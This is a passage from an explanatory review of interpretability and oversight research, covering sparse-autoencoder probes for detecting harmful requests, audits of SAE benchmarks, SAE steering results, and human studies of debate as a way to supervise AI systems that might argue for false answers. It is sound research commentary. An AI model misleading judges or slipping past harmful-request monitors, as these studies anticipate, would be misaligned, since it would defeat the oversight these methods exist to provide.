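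The researchers chose to test detection of harmful requests. The usual tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples. A dense probe uses all the activations, while a sparse probe on a sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses only a few of the SAE's features.

A probe can pick up misleading cues as well as the property it is meant to detect. If all the harmful examples happened to end in a full stop, a probe might learn to detect full stops, and would then fail on new data. Smith and colleagues expected a dense probe to do better on familiar data because it could use all the available information, but they expected a sparse probe to do better on unfamiliar data, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up misleading cues.

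### Detecting harmful requests

The team used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and SAEs from DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection. They trained the probes on 4,046 requests and tested them on another 1,014 of the same kind. The unfamiliar test set had 3,850 requests from other datasets. Both sets included disguised harmful requests and harmless ones that looked harmful, but the disguises in the unfamiliar set did not appear in the training data.

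The team measured each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Dense probes reached 1.0 on both familiar sets and 0.999 on the unfamiliar one. Probes on a single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. Probes on about twenty features sorted familiar requests almost perfectly but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, which the team called "the opposite of what we predicted".

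The dense probe scored 0.999, so no SAE probe could have beaten it by a meaningful margin. The experiment could only test whether SAEs came close. The team had said in advance that coming close would be encouraging, so the dense probe's near-perfect score doesn't explain the disappointment.

### The team suspects its own setup

DeepMind first suspected the SAEs' training data. It had trained its SAEs for the chat model on web text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's replies, so they might have missed features that matter in conversations. The team tried training new SAEs on chat data and, separately, training the existing ones further on it. Each approach closed about half the gap to the dense probe.

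The rescue hypothesis was therefore partly right, and testing only the original SAEs would have made the method look worse than it is. Smith and colleagues then varied the procedure, for example by resetting some features before the extra training or adding the probe's training prompts to the data. None of these changes made a clear difference, although the team acknowledges that its measurements may have been too noisy to show one.

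The SAE probes might also have done worse because they were restricted to a few features. To test this, the team trained dense probes on x', the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. These probes could use all the information the SAE had kept, so any shortfall had to come from the SAE itself.

| SAE | Loss on familiar test data | Loss on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
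| With extra chat training | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The SAE had discarded or distorted information that hardly mattered for familiar requests but mattered for unfamiliar ones. Raising the limit on the number of features could not have fixed that.

The team also found a flaw in the data rather than the SAEs. One of the SAE features that best separated the two kinds of request was responding to question marks, which worked because only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers removed this cue and others like it from the data, which presumably helped the dense probe too. The final comparison therefore doesn't count the SAEs' usefulness in exposing the problem.

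Four explanations remained. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would fail. The SAEs might have learned the right concepts imprecisely, or missed some of them. Or they might represent misleading cues as cleanly as relevant concepts, in which case making a probe sparse would not favor the relevant ones. Smith and colleagues guessed that several of these were true. They had also become "a lot more confused" about whether even an ideal SAE should beat a dense probe on unfamiliar data.

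That last doubt matters because, to predict success from "SAEs find the model's concepts", the team also had to assume that a classifier using few concepts generalizes better. This auxiliary hypothesis is about classifiers in general, so no improvement to the SAEs could make it true.

### A hundred and thirteen datasets

A single task might be a bad match for SAEs, so in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with a different family of SAEs.

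Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether SAE probes would improve the results of a practitioner who already had the standard tools. For each task, they simulated this practitioner by trying five ordinary methods, such as logistic regression and small neural networks, with ten hyperparameter settings each. They picked whichever did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. They ran this procedure with and without SAE probes among the options. This guards against a common error, in which researchers try many SAEs and compare the one with the best test score to a single baseline.

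With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected SAE probes to help little under easy conditions, so they made the tasks harder. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer up to 19 times as common as the other, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain at any level of difficulty. On eight tasks with unfamiliar test data, such as translated text or altered names, logistic regression generally did better than SAE probes.

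In one of those tasks, an SAE probe had to detect the phrase "living room". One feature did this with a score of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Misleading cues were a smaller problem. When the researchers had another AI model remove features that looked irrelevant, scores on unfamiliar data rose by 0.024 on this task and 0.052 on another, much less than the drop from familiar to unfamiliar data.

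Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one biology task. Their probes combined information from every token in a prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni's team combined tokens for the SAE probes, the share of tasks on which those probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the ordinary probes also used the whole prompt, through a learned weighting of tokens, the share fell to 8.7%, so most of the apparent gain had come from a weak baseline.

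The study's case against SAEs is also open to doubt. The researchers worked at the layer where the ordinary methods did best, and SAE probes might have done better at another. They also concede that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

The company Goodfire reported a success for SAEs in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), which describes probes that find names, addresses and other personal data in messages to a Japanese firm's AI agent. For privacy reasons, the developers trained the probes on invented messages and then tested them on real ones. SAE probes kept their accuracy on the real messages much better than probes on raw activations did. But they only matched a small fine-tuned language model on one measure and did worse than it on another.

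Goodfire suggests several reasons why its results differed from earlier work. The change from invented to real data may have been larger, the probes classified single tokens instead of whole prompts, and much of the text was Japanese. The SAE was also smaller, with 8 times as many features as the model had activations, compared with 32 times in most earlier work. Any of these could be the auxiliary choice responsible for the difference. Goodfire did find an advantage on Japanese text with an SAE of the larger size, but it tested that SAE on data similar to the training set, so the result is weak evidence about transfer to new data.

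### How the failures add up

Smith and colleagues called their own results "disheartening" but did not think these alone justified a change of direction. They argued that no single failure was strong evidence, because nobody yet knew which tasks suit SAEs. They changed direction because the failures had added up. Other teams had reported disappointing results for probing, for steering and for making a model forget dangerous knowledge, and most of the successes involved rather artificial tasks. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they do better than other methods. It gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority but kept them as a tool.

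An example with invented numbers shows why this reasoning can be sound. Suppose that SAEs would beat good baselines on a third of well-chosen tasks if they were a big step forward, and on one in twenty if they were not. The probability of failure on one task is then 0.67 if they are a big step forward and 0.95 if they are not. One failure lowers a prior of 0.5 that SAEs are a big step forward only to 0.41, but five independent failures lower it to 0.15.

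But the failures were not fully independent. Both probing studies relied mainly on Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and two researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, worked on both. A weakness in those SAEs would have affected both studies. The repetition on Llama reduces this worry. So does a comparison of eight SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B, in which newer designs did slightly, but not significantly, better at probing.

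The accumulated failures are mainly evidence against the strong claim that SAEs will transform interpretability. They are weaker evidence about whether models store concepts as directions, or whether SAEs are useful for exploring a model when nobody knows what to look for. Smith and colleagues distinguished these claims and still expected SAEs to be useful for exploration.

### Was it the right test?

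The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that DeepMind had misunderstood what its probing experiments tested. In his view, they tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. That hypothesis may be false, but it is "not fundamentally a claim about SAEs". He argued that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly and completely into understandable concepts, sparse probes on its features might not generalize much better than dense ones.

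Marks counts a linear probe used only to sort requests as ordinary machine learning, because it does not explain anything about the model. When such a probe beats an SAE, Marks concludes that the task did not need interpretability, and that researchers should lower their expectations for interpretability as a whole, not just for SAEs. This moves the blame away from the method, partly onto an auxiliary hypothesis about classifiers and partly onto the wider interpretability agenda.

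Nanda replied that the probing result was only one part of the case against SAEs, which also included other failed applications, known defects such as missing features, and the scarcity of convincing successes. Nanda also defended the test, arguing that if the case for SAEs is that they are useful, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. Nanda would have accepted a narrow loss, but took the clear gap to mean that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, "whether because harmful intent isn't a true concept, or because our SAEs suck".

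The two positions are largely compatible because they concern different claims. Nanda's reply is evidence against the claim that SAEs are useful for this kind of task, whatever the reason for the failure, but it doesn't show that SAEs misrepresent the model. If harmful intent isn't one of the model's own concepts, an accurate SAE should not contain a feature for it, and the dense probe does better because it can combine many small pieces into the human category. A reader of DeepMind's post suggested testing the two claims separately by having the probes predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request, instead of how people label the request.

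Marks would also accept a test in which people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may rely on. Marks and others had earlier done this with a classifier that was supposed to recognize professions but had learned to rely on gender. They removed the features related to gender without needing data that separated gender from profession. But someone later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, and Marks accepted that this weakened the evidence. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks then recommended leaving problems that show up readily in a model's behaviour to standard machine learning. Detecting harmful requests with reliable labels is close to that kind of problem.

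### Random baselines

Before 2025, much of the confidence in SAEs came from benchmarks that score the SAEs themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a good score shows that an SAE has learned anything meaningful. They built SAEs whose important parts stayed random. In one version the feature directions stayed at their random starting values, in another the encoder's weights stayed random, and in a third the directions could move only a limited distance.

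| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Can an AI model describe what activates a feature? | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Can a single feature identify a concept? | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Can features change one fact and leave others alone? | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are for the more successful random versions, and "random" here still allows some learning. In the third version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Under that rule, a direction could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to its start. Two unrelated directions in a space of 2,304 activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the rule leaves room for a good deal of learning.

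The stricter versions did worse on some measures. With completely fixed directions, the score for changing facts was 0.57 to 0.62, well below that of trained SAEs. But on single-feature probing, this version reached 0.70 in one comparison, the same as the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues think this is partly because the dictionary is so large, since among tens of thousands of features some will match almost any concept by chance. They present the results as a criticism of the benchmarks and "not a verdict against SAEs".

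### An audit of the benchmarks

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE benchmarks. A good measure should give the same SAE nearly the same score each time, give higher scores as an SAE trains, and rank SAEs correctly on artificial data whose true features are known. The two measures that test what happens when researchers switch off the features most closely linked to a concept failed badly. At some settings, both gave SAEs lower scores the longer they trained. On the artificial data, one of them ranked an SAE whose features exactly matched the true ones below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

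The most reliable measure was a form of sparse probing modelled on Kantamneni's study, with all 113 datasets. Repeated scores for the same SAE varied by about 0.2%. The older form, with five datasets, was much noisier. On the SAE that Chanin examined, two single scores for one-feature probes had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. Korznikov's gap between 0.72 and 0.69 is smaller than that, so a single run of the five-dataset form could not have shown whether training helped.

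Two SAEs can also get similar benchmark scores with different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million and 500 million tokens. Their scores on single-feature probing were similar, but for one design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features closely matched. The similar scores make it less plausible that SAEs did worse than simple probes because they had too little training data.

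### When the core idea is true by construction

Researchers can test an SAE on artificial activations that they build as sums of a few directions. The core idea is then certainly true, which researchers can't be sure of with a real model, so if the SAE doesn't find the directions, the fault must lie in the SAE or its training.

Korznikov and colleagues generated activations with 100 entries each by combining 3,200 directions, about 20 of them active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to be true in real models, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost exclusively the most common ones. The fourth, which allows a fixed number of active features, recovered 43%. Yet all four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally be considered a fairly good reconstruction.

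*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested which part of the SAE was at fault. It replaced the SAE's encoder, which estimates the active features in one quick step, with a slower algorithm that solves for them afresh on each input, using a given dictionary of feature directions. With the true dictionary, the algorithm recovered the active directions almost perfectly, and a classifier trained on its output was about 97% accurate on combinations of concepts absent from the training data. With the SAE's own dictionary, the algorithm did hardly better than the SAE, so the main fault was in the directions the SAE had learned.

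With artificial data, the researchers could test each part separately, like Duhem's watchmaker. On real models they had no true dictionary to insert, so they learned one by an older method. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, the older method averaged 95.8%, a probe on raw activations 95.6% and an SAE 94.6%. The older method beat the raw probe by only 0.2 points, and the tests used only familiar kinds of data, but we would expect this order if SAEs did worse because their dictionaries were poor.

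Assuming the core idea is right, these experiments make it less likely that the setup is adequate. SAEs can fail badly even when activations have exactly the structure that the superposition hypothesis describes, so their failure on real models is weaker evidence against that hypothesis. That failure is still evidence against SAEs as researchers currently train them. Real activations may also have a structure that none of the artificial data captures.

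### What the audits change

Unreliable benchmarks cast more doubt on the reported successes of SAEs than on their failures. Many earlier claims about the quality of SAEs rested on benchmark scores that a partly random SAE can nearly match. DeepMind and Kantamneni's team instead measured how well classifiers sorted labelled examples. Dense probes scored 0.999 on DeepMind's unfamiliar set, so a method that worked could clearly score well on this measure.

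An invented example shows the combined effect. Suppose good benchmark scores had raised someone's confidence in the core idea from 0.5 to 0.8, and this person gave the SAEs a 0.7 chance of being adequate. The failure at probing then lowers confidence in the idea to 0.55. Now suppose that, after reading the audits, the same person concludes that the benchmark scores were worthless and that the SAEs had only a 0.3 chance of being adequate. The failure is now weaker evidence against the idea, but confidence starts at 0.5 instead of 0.8 and falls to 0.41, so distrusting the setup leaves this person less confident in the idea than before.

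The table lists the suspects and what researchers have found about each.

| Candidate culprit | Tested? | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs had not seen chat data | Yes, by retraining | Closed about half the gap |
| Probes used too few features | Yes, with about twenty features and with full reconstructions | Helped on familiar data, but a gap remained on unfamiliar data |
| SAEs lose information | Yes, with probes on reconstructions | Small loss on familiar data, larger on unfamiliar data |
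| Misleading cues in the data | Partly, by cleaning data and removing features | Removing features gave modest gains on two tasks |
| The task did not suit SAEs | Partly, on 113 datasets | No average gain, though Goodfire reports a success elsewhere |
| Design of the SAE | Yes, eight designs | No significant improvement in probing |
| Too little SAE training data | Yes, on familiar tasks | Little effect on single-feature probing |
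| Choice of layer | Not in the main comparison | Unknown; the layer suited the ordinary probes |
| The encoder | Yes, on artificial data | Replacing it hardly helped |
| The dictionary | Yes, on artificial data; indirectly on real models | Main fault on artificial data; a different dictionary method did slightly better on real models |
| The measure of success | Yes, for SAE benchmarks | Two measures failed; large-scale sparse probing was the most reliable |
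| Harmful intent is not one of the model's concepts | No | Unknown |
| Classifiers with few concepts do not generalize better | Not separately | Unknown; Marks's main suspect |

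## What changed when sparse autoencoders were tested again at steering?

A probe only reads a model's activations. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) should also help with steering, which means changing a model's output by altering its activations while it runs. In 2024 Anthropic made a version of Claude bring up the Golden Gate Bridge repeatedly by amplifying a single SAE feature. But in a large comparison in January 2025, SAEs were much worse at steering than simpler methods. Other researchers have since got better scores with SAEs, but they changed several auxiliary choices at once, so it is hard to tell what went wrong the first time.

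### The original result

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of making Gemma 2 chat models work a given concept into their answers. The model received an ordinary instruction, such as a request for a poem, and had to follow it while also bringing in the concept. The concepts were descriptions of SAE features from Neuronpedia, a website where language models label features by looking at the texts that activate them. Every concept therefore came with a feature that supposedly stood for it. To steer with a feature, the researchers added its direction to the activations:

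```
steered x = x + α × m × v
```

Here x is the list of activations, v is the feature's direction, m is the feature's largest activation, and α is the steering strength. Steering has no visible effect when α is too small and makes the model repeat itself when α is too large. The team therefore used some instructions to choose the best α for each concept and scored the method on others.

A language model acted as judge. It gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

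```
score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)
```

If any of the three marks is zero, the overall score is zero. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives examples from a later test with the same scoring. A model steered towards alcohol was asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about drinking, which earned 1.5. When asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, a model steered towards China recommended sights in Beijing. This answer got full marks for the concept but none for following the instruction, so it scored 0.

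The main scores for the 9-billion-parameter model were:

| Method | How it brings in the concept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A prompt tells the model to include it | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | Trains an edit to the activations | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns to detect and steer from labelled examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
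| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | Amplifies the feature with that label | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE-A | Amplifies the feature that best detects the concept in labelled examples | 0.186 | 0.143 |

(The two layers had different sets of concepts, so even prompting has two scores.)

*AxBench* attributes the poor steering scores partly to the automatic labels. If a feature labelled "baseball" represents something else, amplifying it will score no points for baseball, however well it steers. But SAE-A did not rely on those labels and steered no better.

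### Detecting a concept and producing it

One explanation for SAE-A's failure is that a feature can be good at detecting a concept without being useful for producing it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which respond to particular words in the text, from output features, which make the model write particular words. One input feature in the smaller Gemma model responded strongly to the word "primary". Steering with it at moderate strength had no clear effect, and at high strength the model wrote "school school school", as if continuing from "primary". An output feature promoted words for hair. When it was used at a suitable strength, the model completed "She saw a" as a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

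To find output features, the team first multiplied each feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn activations into words. This gives the 20 tokens that the feature should promote. They then amplified the feature while the model read a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and checked the tokens' chances of coming next:

```
P            = (1 − r/V) × p
output score = P(feature amplified) − P(feature left alone)
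```

Here p is the probability of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, r is its rank and V is the size of the vocabulary. The calculation needs no labelled examples. Features in the first half of the model mostly tracked the input, while features with high output scores were mostly in the last third, and few features had both properties.

On *AxBench*'s concepts for the 9-billion-parameter model, dropping features with low output scores raised the average:

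| SAE steering | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| As *AxBench* reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Rerun by Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Rerun, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Rerun, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement by comparing the last row with the first. Filtering raised the score to 1.9 times that of their own unfiltered rerun at layer 20, but only 1.2 times at layer 31. At layer 31, the unfiltered rerun had already produced three quarters of the total gain.

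Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered rerun scored higher because they had sampled different instructions or because language models are unstable judges. They had also changed the judge, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the way the score was calculated. According to Jørgensen and Hansen, the benchmark computes a harmonic mean for each answer and then averages the results. Arad and colleagues first averaged the points for concept, instruction and fluency across answers, then took the harmonic mean. Suppose there are two fluent answers, one that includes the concept perfectly but ignores the instruction, and one that follows the instruction perfectly but omits the concept. Each gets 0 under the benchmark's method, so the average is 0. Averaging first gives 1, 1 and 2 points, with a harmonic mean of 1.2. Averaging first cannot lower a score, so some of the gain may come from the change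 in calculation.

An independent test also found that the filter improves steering. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained its own SAEs and filtered with the same output score. On Gemma 2 9B, at layer 20, filtering raised the steering score from 0.142 to 0.255, a factor of 1.8, and the gains on two smaller models were similar. The relative gain therefore looks real, but the filtered score was less than half of the 0.546 in the earlier rerun.

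In the abstract of the published version, Arad and colleagues describe the filtered SAEs as "matching the performance of existing supervised methods". This is generous, since the SAEs reached 91% of LoRA's score at layer 20 and 81% at layer 31. The LoRA scores also came from the original benchmark, which used a different judge and different instructions. Filtering out a feature also removes its concept from the test, so the SAEs' average covers only the remaining concepts, while LoRA's covers all of them.

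### Several changes at once

Jørgensen and Hansen went further in May 2026 and replaced the automatic labels. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to physics, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each post they measured how often a feature was active, and predicted a tag whenever that frequency passed a threshold. They then scored how well each feature predicted each tag:

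```
match = 2TP / (2TP + w × FP + FN)
```

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of correct predictions, false alarms and misses. The weight w makes scores comparable between common and rare tags. With the paper's settings, w is about 10 for a tag that appears on 1% of posts, so one false alarm counts as much as ten misses. The score therefore favours features that are almost never active without the tag.

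They dropped rare tags and features with low output scores, and kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag. On several forums, steering with these features came close to the LoRA score in *AxBench*. It remained below prompting. These are the choices that changed:

| Choice | *AxBench* | Jørgensen and Hansen | Evidence about its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of features | Automatic descriptions | Users' tags | Not isolated |
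| Pairs tested | Sampled from Neuronpedia | The 50 best matches, from tags with enough posts | Selected features beat random ones even under their old names |
| Filter for effect on output | None | Output score above 0.001 | Removing it cost little |
| Steering strength | Tuned for each concept | Tuned for each pair, over 20 values and 20 instructions | Not isolated, but random features still scored about as before |
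| Way of steering | Add the direction | Hold the feature at a fixed value | Holding it fixed did worse in *AxBench* |
| Sparsity of the SAE | Lower | About 10 active features per token | Little effect |
| Layer | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 | Not isolated |

The separate steering strengths are less of a change than they seem. Jørgensen and Hansen write that the original benchmark used one strength for all features, but *AxBench* had tuned it for each concept. The new way of steering is also close to the old one. Holding a feature at α, while keeping the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, works out as:

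```
steered x = x + (α − z) × v
```

where z is how active the feature already was. Most features are inactive on most tokens, so z is usually zero and the model gets the same kind of push as before.

As a control, Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels. The scores were largely consistent with the original ones, so the new evaluation alone did not make ordinary features look good. The selected features still steered better than random ones when given their old labels, even without the output filter, so part of the gain came from choosing better features. It is unknown how much the new labels added.

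The output filter may matter even if removing it from the finished pipeline barely changes the score, because that test measures only what the filter adds to the other changes. Suppose a score is 0.20 with neither of two changes, 0.50 with either one alone and 0.55 with both. Removing either change lowers the score by only 0.05, though together they raised it by 0.35. Something like this may have happened here. The filter nearly doubled the score at layer 20 when it was the only selection step, but it may add less when features are also chosen for matching a tag very closely, if those features already tend to be good output features.

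Jørgensen and Hansen ran into the same difficulty with one of their own choices. They had adopted the weighted match score after poor early results with the ordinary one, in which w is 1. When they tried the ordinary score again, it worked well. They suspect that the poor results had been caused by the minimum number of posts per tag, which they had since raised from 20 to 50.

### A different question

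*AxBench* measured how well each method steers towards concepts chosen in advance. The newer test started from the features and kept the concepts that fitted them. Both results could be true of the same SAE. A hypothetical SAE with good features for a tenth of all concepts might score 0.60 on those and 0.15 on the rest, for an average of 0.195. It would look like a failure on a benchmark that sampled concepts at random, but a success on one that kept only the best tenth.

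Comparing SAE-A with the newer pipeline suggests the same conclusion. Both used labelled examples to match features with concepts. SAE-A had to find a feature for every concept on the list and gained nothing, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could drop any concept without a good match. Being free to drop concepts may therefore matter more than having labels, though the two procedures also differed in other ways.

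Selecting concepts also makes "close to LoRA" harder to interpret. Jørgensen and Hansen copied LoRA's score from the original benchmark instead of training LoRA on the new concepts. They reran prompting, and its score improved too, possibly because a short tag is easier to understand than an automatic description. LoRA might have improved for the same reason. Answering the original question would require fixing a list of concepts in advance, running every method on it, and counting a missing feature as a failure.

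The language model judge can also score answers too low. When steered towards Spain, the model wrote a code comment in Spanish, and the judge gave it no points for the concept. A small trial with Danish students suggested that people would rate some answers higher than the judge did, but found no clear evidence that the judge favoured one method over another.

### Labels and unsupervised discovery

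Part of the appeal of SAEs is that they find concepts nobody has listed. Using tags to name features loses some of this benefit, because the researcher can recognize only features that match a tag. A feature for something that Stack Exchange users never discuss, or have no word for, stays unnamed, and these features may be the most interesting ones in a safety audit.

Labels also make stronger competing methods possible. Anyone with posts tagged "baseball" can subtract the average activation on posts without the tag from the average on posts with it, and steer with the difference, without an SAE. This baseline beat ordinary SAE steering in the original benchmark, but Jørgensen and Hansen did not run it on their tags. The output score of Arad and colleagues fits the original promise better, because it needs only the model and its vocabulary.

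Jørgensen and Hansen make only modest claims about the practical uses of feature steering, which they call "controlled damage" to the model. They see its main value in research, as a check on what a feature means. A feature that is active on posts about alcohol might be responding to some quirk of the forum. If amplifying it makes the model talk about alcohol, the "alcohol" label has passed a test that does not depend on the forum posts. This test is useful even if LoRA or a prompt would have steered the model better.

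### Why layer 17 matters

A pipeline with several adjustable settings can produce a good result simply because someone kept adjusting them until it did. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned theirs by hand, repeatedly changing the settings and checking the steering results, and found it sensitive to two of them. They tuned only on layer 32 and seven of the forums, then applied the final settings to layer 17 and the other four forums (chemistry, cooking, computer science and politics).

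The pipeline also worked on layer 17, which is good evidence that it had not merely been fitted to the quirks of layer 32. The four untouched forums at layer 17 are the cleanest test, since neither the layer nor the subject had influenced the settings. Testing on a new layer and new forums does not address the selection of concepts, because the pipeline picks its 50 best pairs afresh on every layer and forum. It also does not show that the method works on other models, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not manage to steer well with Llama 3.1 8B and a different collection of SAEs.

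### Does an SAE have to be very sparse?

Another possible excuse for the original failure was that the SAEs had too many features active at once. Wang and colleagues seemed to offer some support for this. They trained 90 SAEs, covering three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to about 820 active features per token. They scored each SAE on steering and on interpretability, which they measured by testing whether a language model could use a feature's description to predict which texts activate it.

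Interpretability and steering scores were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.30. In about 65% of pairs of SAEs, the more interpretable one also steered better. The correlation was 0.54 in the sparsest group and slightly negative in the two least sparse groups. These group figures are rough because each group had only 15 SAEs.

Jørgensen and Hansen contrast this with their own finding that high sparsity made little difference, but the two results conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues measured how well interpretability predicts steering at each level of sparsity, not how well sparse SAEs steer. Their sparsest SAEs also had about five times as many active features as the sparsest ones in the later study. When they kept only features that strongly changed how confident the model was about its next word, the overall correlation fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable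 from zero. Jørgensen and Hansen had also selected their features, so it is not surprising that sparsity mattered little. Their comparison is evidence against the excuse, at least for this collection of SAEs.

Selecting features by this change in confidence also gave higher steering scores than selecting them by output score, 0.289 against 0.255 on Gemma 2 9B. But Wang and colleagues sorted the features into tiers, tried steering with several, and kept the best for each SAE. That tends to inflate the score, and a gap this small might not appear in a new test.

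### What the failure refuted

*AxBench* refuted the claim that someone can look up an SAE feature by its automatic label, amplify it, and steer about as well as with simple supervised methods. Later work has strengthened that conclusion. Wang and colleagues trained new SAEs and scored 0.142 without feature selection, and the random features in Jørgensen and Hansen's test did about as badly as the original ones. Even carefully selected features still score below prompting on this benchmark.

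The ranking of methods can differ on other tasks. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, tried to make Gemma 2 9B answer entirely in lower-case letters. A plain instruction worked 80% of the time, the better of two SAE features 92%, and the difference in average activations 96%. The SAE feature worked even though its description had no obvious connection with lower case. For output in the JSON data format, the activation difference succeeded 98% of the time and the best SAE feature 44%. On mathematics problems, SAE steering did better than the activation difference.

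The original failure did not refute the claim that SAEs contain some features that steer a model towards a concept people can name, and the filtered and selected features are direct evidence for it. It remains open whether SAEs have such features for most of the concepts someone might want, and whether they offer anything that a supervised method trained on the same labels would not.

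## Why did debate fail to help judges in 2022 and help them later?

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less picks the winner. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a system trained to win debates should learn to avoid false claims, because its opponent would expose them. Two studies in 2022 found no benefit to judges, and several later ones found a clear benefit. But the later studies also compared debate with a different baseline, so their success does not by itself explain the earlier failure.

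### The studies of 2022

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used people in place of AI systems. They took their questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset built on long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each question had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. Fourteen professional writers read the stories and argued for whichever answer the team assigned them. Each argument could have at most 500 characters, with up to three short excerpts as evidence. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

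The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question, which was too short to read the story but long enough to search it. They saw the story alone, the story with excerpts supporting both answers, or the story with excerpts and arguments. About half of the questions had wrong answers that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with excerpts, and 71.7% with excerpts and arguments. On the other questions, judges also did slightly worse with the arguments than without them.

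Parrish's team suggested several reasons. Debate might need rebuttals, but the writers had worked independently, so neither side pointed out flaws in the other's case. The time limit was artificial, although varying it between 60 and 120 seconds in a pilot had made almost no difference. About a quarter of the judges who answered a survey mistrusted the arguments, but those judges were as accurate as the rest. The team did not regard the result as strong evidence against debate in general.

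A second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), tested the first of these excuses by having writers rebut the existing arguments. The team also allowed five minutes per judgement and kept only the better half of 32 trial judges. Judges answered once after the opening arguments and again after the rebuttals, and could abstain. Under the simpler of two scoring rules, they were right 72.8% of the time before the rebuttals and 72.2% after. With excerpts but no arguments, they were right 74.8% of the time at both stages. None of these differences was significant, though a study with 16 judges could have missed a small benefit.

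The second study added a turn, allowed more time and used better judges, and still found no gain. This result counts against all three explanations for the earlier failure, at least for changes of this size. A success would have been harder to interpret, because any of the three changes could have produced it.

### Hiding the text from the judge

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions from the same collection but did not let the judge read the story. Nineteen people, most of them experienced competitive debaters, took turns as debaters and judges. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could question both sides and decided when to stop.

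The team compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert who has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so debate no longer had an advantage.

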